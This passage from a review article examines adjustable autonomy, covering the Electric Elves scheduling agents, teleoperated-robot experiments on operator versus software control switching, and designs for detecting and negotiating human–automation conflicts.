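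The penalty for postponing depends on the number of people, the length of the delay and how often the meeting has already moved. A fourth postponement has an infinite penalty, so nothing like the earlier series of 50 can happen again. Asking through a mobile phone has a higher penalty than opening a window on the user's computer. Solving the process gives a policy, which specifies the best action for each state. In one such policy, Friday asks the user, waits if there is no reply, and may then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

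Users could also write constraints, some of which prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. They could require Friday to consult them at the start of a meeting whenever they were in the office, because they knew they would reply there. The software rules out any action that might lead to a prohibited state, even several steps later, and finds the best remaining policy. In one test, adding ten constraints from the group's users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%. The ten constraints left a huge number of possible strategies, and no single user was willing or able to write ten, so Friday still had to make most choices by expected utility.

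### Results in the office

Ten people in the group used the new version heavily from June to December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the changes by itself. The group also chose presenters through auctions in which the agents bid on their users' behalf. Agents settled five of the seven auctions, and a person settled the other two, one of them because of a visitor.

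Scerri and colleagues report that the new agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the old ones. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the users belonged to the researchers' own group and nobody ran the two versions side by side. The researchers also acknowledge that users' opinions are too subjective to show whether the decisions were optimal.

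The system also affected its users' behaviour. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had lost privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on what went wrong and why, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms in offices.

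Scerri and colleagues also used their formula to calculate the value of simple strategies for different meetings and locations:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide now | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user takes part: in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small: away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small: at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
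| Large, user only listens: in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large: away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large: at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely did far worse in every case, with values from −277 down to about −2 × 10¹⁷, because the penalty for waiting rose exponentially.

The researchers conclude that different situations need different strategies, but their figures support a narrower claim. "Ask, then decide" is the best strategy or within 0.2 of it in every row. However, the calculation assumes that the agent takes control back at the best possible time, which varies. For a user who is away from a large meeting, asking first is worth no more than deciding immediately. In these cases, context mostly determines how long the agent should wait for an answer, and the five-minute limit was wrong because it was fixed.

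The decision process usually chose the strategy that the formula favoured, apart from some postponements before asking. This tests whether the two calculations agree, but not whether either suits real users. A comparison with Goodrich and co-workers' experiments on remotely operated robots is a little more informative. Those robots lost less performance under operator neglect when they had more autonomy, and the formula produces curves of a similar shape. But Scerri and colleagues made the comparison after the experiment and chose the values that represented each control system.

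Closing an auction turned out to need a much simpler method. Meetings were alike and bids followed a fairly regular pattern, so the same strategy worked each time. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that asked the team leader and then decided. When run on the records of three auctions, the short program closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the original. A fixed rule can therefore be enough if the relevant context hardly changes.

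### Where the numbers come from

The reply times came from experience with the users. On average, people took five minutes to answer a message on their office computers, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The costs were harder to establish, because no sensor can measure the nuisance of a postponed meeting. The designers set them as weights in the reward, then varied the weights to see how the policy changed.

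Most changes had the expected effects. Less obviously, as the penalty for postponing a meeting rose, Friday asked its user in more states at first and then in fewer. Friday can safely postpone without asking when the penalty is small and can safely rule out postponing when it is very large, so the user's judgement matters most in between. Small errors in the weights made little difference near the values used in the office, but elsewhere they could change the policy sharply, especially errors in the value of a meeting held without the user.

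In the invented example, large errors in the estimated mean reply time matter more than small ones. If the agent assumes 18 minutes and the true figure is 22, it will ask when it should decide, but it loses only about 0.2. If it assumes 10 minutes and the true figure is 50, it gets 4.4 on average instead of the 6.0 it would have got by deciding at once. Without the last-minute decision as a fallback, the same error would leave it with 0.0. A strategy that ends with the agent taking back control therefore gives some protection against bad estimates, provided the agent's own decision is reasonable.

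Errors in the values can matter as much. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user's answer is always correct, but a user who promises to arrive in 15 minutes may take 30. If the person's decision in the example is worth 8 instead of 10, the break-even reply time falls from 20 minutes to 10, and asking the person at the desk is no better than deciding now. An agent can also overrate its own decision. If that decision is really worth 2, the agent should be willing to ask anyone whose mean reply time is under 40 minutes.

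The distribution of reply times also matters. Silence often suggests that the person is away, but an exponential distribution makes a reply in the next minute as likely after 14 minutes of silence as at the start. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the person is at the desk, with a mean reply time of 10 minutes, or out, with a mean of 50, and considers the two equally likely. At first, the chance of a reply in the next minute is about 6%, which justifies asking because the break-even chance is 5%. As the silence continues, the person is more likely to be out, and after about 6.4 minutes the chance falls below 5%. The agent should then take control back. In this example, the strategy is worth 6.1, slightly more than the 6.0 for deciding at once or for waiting until just before the deadline.

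Reply times also depend on how many questions the agent asks. Scerri and colleagues treat each decision separately, but note that transferring many decisions to one user makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If an agent sends ten requests because each looks worthwhile on its own, the reply-time estimate that justified the first may no longer be accurate by the tenth.

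## Who judges context better, the operator or the software?

Friday's calculations relied on advance estimates of reply times and costs, and an operator may know that those estimates are wrong today. The delivery robot's operator may have heard that a marathon will close the main road at noon, or that the parcel contains a wedding cake, neither of which the robot's sensors can detect.

But the operator may be busy with another robot or not paying attention. Software takes its readings as often in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first, though it can use only the facts it measures and has rules for. Only software can change the level of autonomy when the radio link fails or the operator falls ill. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give this as a reason to want a control switcher even if it chooses no better than a person.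 Their experiments test how well the operator and the software choose, but not this benefit.

### Operators against fixed levels

An operator's judgement is worth having only if operators who can change the level of autonomy do better than operators who can't. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 24 people take a simulated robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres and back, guided only by the robot's camera and a map. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner, which made it harder for the robot to drive itself. In another, they gave each participant ten cards showing pairs of rotated shapes to compare, which made it harder for the participant to drive. They told participants to put the cards first.

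Each participant did the course three times: under manual control, in an autonomous mode in which they only clicked destinations on the map, and with a button that switched between the two. The averages for the 23 people with usable data were:

| Average per run | Manual only | Autonomous only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
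| Time plus 10 s per collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operators who could switch modes did better on the combined score than those in either fixed mode (p < 0.01). Compared with manual control, they saved only 16 seconds but had about 75% fewer collisions. They found the work harder than leaving everything to the robot, perhaps because they had to keep deciding whether they or the robot should drive. Participants spent about the same amount of time on the cards in all three modes.

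The course made these decisions fairly easy. The noise and the cards never came at the same time, each affected only one of the two drivers, and participants had trained with both. The experiment therefore shows that people use a switch well when they know what the problem is and which driver it affects.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin later ran an experiment in a less controlled setting. From a separate room, twelve volunteers drove a real robot along a corridor and into offices in a university building to look for hazard signs and toys representing living and dead victims. After each search area, they sketched on a floor plan what they had found and the robot's route. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

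Participants who could switch modes finished in 328 seconds on average, compared with 366 seconds under manual control (p < 0.01), and reported less workload (25.9 compared with 38.9, p < 0.05). The trial did not include a run in autonomous mode only, so it shows an advantage only over manual control.

### A switcher that compares the robot with an expert

Neither result says whether software should be able to change the level as well. To find out, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin built what they call an expert-guided mixed-initiative control switcher. The expert is a second copy of the navigation software, which plans on an idealised map without noise or unexpected obstacles. It continually reports how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, $e_t$, and smooths it:

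$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

Each new reading counts for 6% of the smoothed error, so a brief rise in the error has little effect. The error can't exceed 0.1 metres a second, because the expert never proposes a bigger change of speed than the robot's acceleration allows. If the robot stops and the error stays at 0.1, the smoothed error passes 0.07 after 20 readings.

The figures of 0.06 and 0.07 come from operators' behaviour. The researchers replayed the recorded runs from the 2016 experiment and searched for the values that best reproduced the moments when people pressed the button, penalising any switch more than five seconds from a real one. An error of 0.07 therefore represents the loss of speed at which those operators tended to step in.

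Three fuzzy rules turn the error into a decision:

- If the error is small or medium, keep the present level.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change level.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the present level, because the driver is probably backing out of trouble.

Only the switcher's third rule allows for what the driver might be trying to do. The switcher also doesn't estimate how well the other driver would perform. It can only switch drivers, on the assumption that the new driver can correct the problem and that the operator is willing to give up or accept control.

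A drawback of limiting the error is that it can be the same for careful driving as for a stopped robot. The robot's top speed is 0.4 metres a second. If an operator steers carefully at 0.2 along a clear stretch, the expert will propose 0.3, and the error will be 0.1, as it is when the robot has stopped.

### Mixed initiative in the simulated maze

Seven months after the first experiment, 16 of its participants came back to the same maze, with the same noise and the same kind of card task. In one run, only the software could change the level. In the other, which used mixed initiative, the participant could change it too. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a notice on the screen announced each change by the software. The researchers compared both runs with the same people's earlier run under operator initiative:

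| Average per run | Operator only | Software only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 425 s | 400 s | 378 s |
| Time for a set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative saved 44 seconds compared with operator initiative, and participants also got through the cards faster and felt less burdened (all p < 0.01). The software may not explain all of this improvement, because every participant did the operator-only run first. They had therefore trained in this kind of task and driven the whole maze three times before they used the switcher. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin accept that practice may have contributed, though they think the seven-month gap was long enough to allow other explanations.

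The software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average mixed-initiative run, which seems too few to account for the 44 seconds. It may have helped even when it didn't act, by letting people stop worrying about the robot while they did the cards. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

Comparing the two later runs is fairer because the researchers varied their order. Participants finished 18 seconds sooner when they could change the level themselves than when only the software could (p < 0.01), but their workload was slightly higher (p = 0.05). So the best evidence from the maze is that an operator improves on the software, though it is unclear whether the reverse is true.

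Even so, many of the operators' changes were probably unnecessary. The software made only about three per run. People who switched often in the first experiment tended to do so again seven months later (a correlation of 0.85), and the number of changes was unrelated to how well they performed. The researchers suggest that people switch partly from habit or preference. This complicates any design that learns from operators, including this one, because some of the button presses used to set its threshold may have had nothing to do with the robot's state.

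### Two problems on the real robot

In the university building, all 12 volunteers also did a run with mixed initiative, and this time the researchers rotated the order of all the modes. The advantage seen in the maze disappeared. With mixed initiative, participants took 350 seconds on average and made 1.5 errors in their sketches, against 328 seconds and 0.8 errors when only they could change the level. Neither difference is statistically significant, and a trial with only 12 people could easily have missed a real one, but the results give no evidence that adding the software helps.

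One problem was that the switcher did not detect what the operator was doing. Participants only had to stop in the middle of each room, but some drove up to a hazard sign to read it or to see it in better light. Others were edging past the unexpected box. In both cases the robot deviated from the expert's route or speed, so the error grew and the switcher handed control to the autonomous mode. The same error would have justified switching if the operator had been busy sketching and had left the robot standing.

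When the software interrupted an operator halfway through a manoeuvre, the operator would take control back, and the software might interrupt again if the manoeuvre went on. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin call this a conflict for control. The autonomy level changed 15.1 times per run with mixed initiative, where either the operator or the software could change it, and 9.1 times when only the operator could (p < 0.01). With mixed initiative, the software made 3.4 of the changes and operators made 11.7, about 2.6 more than they made when only they could change the level. This increase is consistent with operators undoing many of the software's changes. Participants said they generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive, and some thought it redundant because pressing the button themselves was easy enough.

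Runs in which the software made more changes tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.68). This could mean that the conflicts slowed the runs down, or that the software stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

The switcher already had a form of minimum dwell time, because it restarted its average after each change and could not act again for a couple of seconds. This did not help, since reading a sign or squeezing past a box takes longer.

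Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin propose that the software should instead infer where the operator is heading. If the operator was driving towards the sign, the software could then determine that the expert's route no longer applied and leave the decision to the operator. The predictive health switcher caused fewer conflicts than this one, but its advance information was about hazards, not the operator's intentions, so that result doesn't test their proposal.

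### What operators lose when the software decides

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), a study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, compares the operator and the software more directly. Participants moved a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. The robot had two levels of autonomy, remote driving and remote monitoring. The operator switched between them in one condition, and the robot did in the other.

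People worked more efficiently and reported less workload when the robot made the changes, but they had a better sense of the situation when they made the changes themselves. The efficiency and workload results agree with the maze experiment, where software alone was 26 seconds faster than operators alone and participants rated the workload much lower. This agreement is useful because practice could explain the maze result.

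The loss of awareness fits Endsley's warning about people who oversee reliable automation. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin did not ask about it, but the sketches in their second trial are close to a test, since a participant who had lost track of the robot would draw the wrong route. Participants made more of these errors with mixed initiative, though the difference was not significant. The Bar-Ilan study relied on participants' ratings of their own awareness, which can be inaccurate. It also had no mixed-initiative condition, so it can't show whether operators and software would have competed for control of the robot.

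### When the operator is wrong

In the university building, the operators had good reasons for their actions that the software lacked the information to recognise. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, set up the opposite case with a real ground robot and 13 staff of a French aerospace institute, all of whom had operated robots before.

The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target. The operator then took over with a joystick to read the words painted on the target's two sides. At that moment the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started driving home by itself. Any movement of the joystick gave control back to the operator until they let go. The correct response was to let the robot leave, which all the participants had learned in training and had practised once.

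Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but afterwards they said they had not noticed the low-battery event or any of the other changes on the screen. The battery icon had turned orange with a message beneath it, the driving-mode display had flashed twice, and the mission stage had changed to "Back to base". An eye tracker confirmed their account, since none of the nine looked at the battery icon during the failure. They spent 95% of that time looking at the video, and their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above rest. The other four glanced at the icon and let the robot go. Their heart rates averaged only 3 beats a minute above rest.

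The experiment shows that experienced people can miss a plain warning minutes after practising the response to it. It doesn't show how often operators make this mistake, because the researchers timed the failure for when people were busiest and included no run without a failure for comparison. A louder warning might help, as might removing something from the screen to break the operator's fixation. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* reports a test of the second technique on a ground robot with a similar battery failure.

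These two cases show that neither the operator nor the software should win every dispute. The robot with the low battery never gets home if the software always gives way, and nobody reads the hazard sign if the operator always does. The software receives the same signal in both cases, because the operator keeps taking the robot off its planned route.

### Detecting conflicts and negotiating the level

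One response to a disagreement between the operator and the software is to work out what it is about. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, object that most designs accept the operator's commands as they are, although operators are fallible too. Their design describes a mission in terms of resources, meaning anything that helps to reach an objective, including energy, information, permissions and tasks. The design records when each resource exists, what it uses up, what it produces, and who created it.

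A conflict is then a mismatch between the plan and what is happening, which appears as an inconsistency in some resource. Because the software records where every resource came from, it can classify the conflict by who disrupted the plan and whose plan suffered. There are four possible parties: the operator, the agent, the outside world, and the procedures that both are supposed to follow. For the delivery robot, some of the combinations might be:

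| Whose plan suffers | Who disrupts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's | The operator | The operator orders a detour that uses the charge reserved for the trip home |
| The operator's | The robot | The robot turns for home while the operator is parking it |
| The operator's | The outside world | A locked gate blocks the route that the operator chose |
| The procedures | The operator | The operator drives along a cycle path where robots are not allowed |

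Once the software has identified the conflict, it reallocates the resources, usually by adding constraints and planning again. It can also do this ahead of time. If the detour would leave too little charge in ten minutes, the software can alert the operator now, while there are still several ways to solve the problem. This would suit the battery case well, because the software can measure the contested resource.

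The design would help less with the hazard sign, because it infers an operator's intentions by matching their commands to known procedures. It could recognise a detour to read a sign only if somebody had written a procedure for one. Identifying the parties to a dispute also doesn't show which of them is right. Mercier and colleagues present definitions and a plan for experiments in which a robot and an operator would search for fires around a factory, but they report no results. The battery experiment, which used a robot from the same French institute, staged a conflict but did not test software that detects conflicts.

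The other response is to let the operator and the software negotiate the level of autonomy. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin suggest an interface through which the operator could refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre and the software could insist in an emergency. They also want the software to give its reasons. A message such as "returning to base, battery at 9%" would have shown the nine operators what they had missed.

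Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024), in *Negotiating Control*, sketch a three-part design for this. A fast part drives the robot using deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. A slow part uses formal logic to check whether the robot's behaviour follows written rules, including social and ethical ones. Both feed a negotiation module, which resolves disagreements with the operator and sets the level of autonomy. Whenever the operator takes control, the system records their actions and uses them to adjust the rewards, so that the robot behaves more like the operator next time.

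Learning from takeovers could reduce conflicts like those in the university building. If operators regularly drive up to hazard signs, the software could learn to treat this as part of the job. But the robot could also learn to ignore a low battery, because most operators in that experiment did. The logical rules might prevent this if one of them covers low batteries.

Bakirtzis and colleagues report no experiment, and they don't specify how the negotiation would run, such as who makes the first offer or what happens if nobody answers. The lack of a rule for unanswered offers matters most for a neglected robot. Suppose the delivery robot has stood still for ten seconds and its software proposes to take over. The operator will refuse if they stopped the robot to let a funeral pass, but won't answer if they have fallen asleep. The software therefore has to decide how long to wait for an answer,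 which is the problem Friday had with its users.

### From students in mazes to working operators

Most of this evidence comes from short runs by people who do not operate robots for a living. Participants in both experiments by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin were mostly male students in their early twenties. They had 20 to 30 minutes of training and drove for about six minutes at a time. The researchers contrast them with the plant workers at Fukushima, who had only brief training and then controlled robots for hours in protective suits while radiation alarms went off. Robot crews at the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep and had poor views.

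It is hard to predict how such conditions would change the results. Exhausted operators would probably miss more, which favours the software, but a collapsed building contains more things that no designer foresaw, which favours the operator and makes it harder to give the expert planner a reliable map.

The problem is common in the field. Reinmund and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed took place in simulations or in physical spaces set up for the research, and they warn that the results may not hold elsewhere. They also found no qualitative evidence about people's experience of working with such robots. Their search favoured technical papers and may have missed some interview studies of robots, but they knew of none that dealt with changing levels of autonomy. The complaints about intrusive switching in the university building suggest that such studies could uncover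 causes that average time and workload would not reveal.

The reviewers also call for better and more consistent measures, and conflicts for control show why. The study of the predictive switcher counted a conflict when the participant reversed a change within two seconds. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin inferred conflicts from the number of changes and from what people told them, and they believe the struggle lasted several seconds. A two-second limit could therefore miss many of the conflicts they describe, and a switcher could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

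In the recent quarry trial by Oberacker and colleagues, both the operator and the robots could initiate a change in autonomy level, but the team ran only one mission and did not compare the two. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Wearables Help Move Cognitive Workload Studies to the Field* (2025) describes people wearing sensors for brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements while they work with military systems under stress. Such recordings could show when an operator is too overloaded to notice a warning. To determine whether the software should then take over, researchers would also have to record what the operator knew that the software did not.
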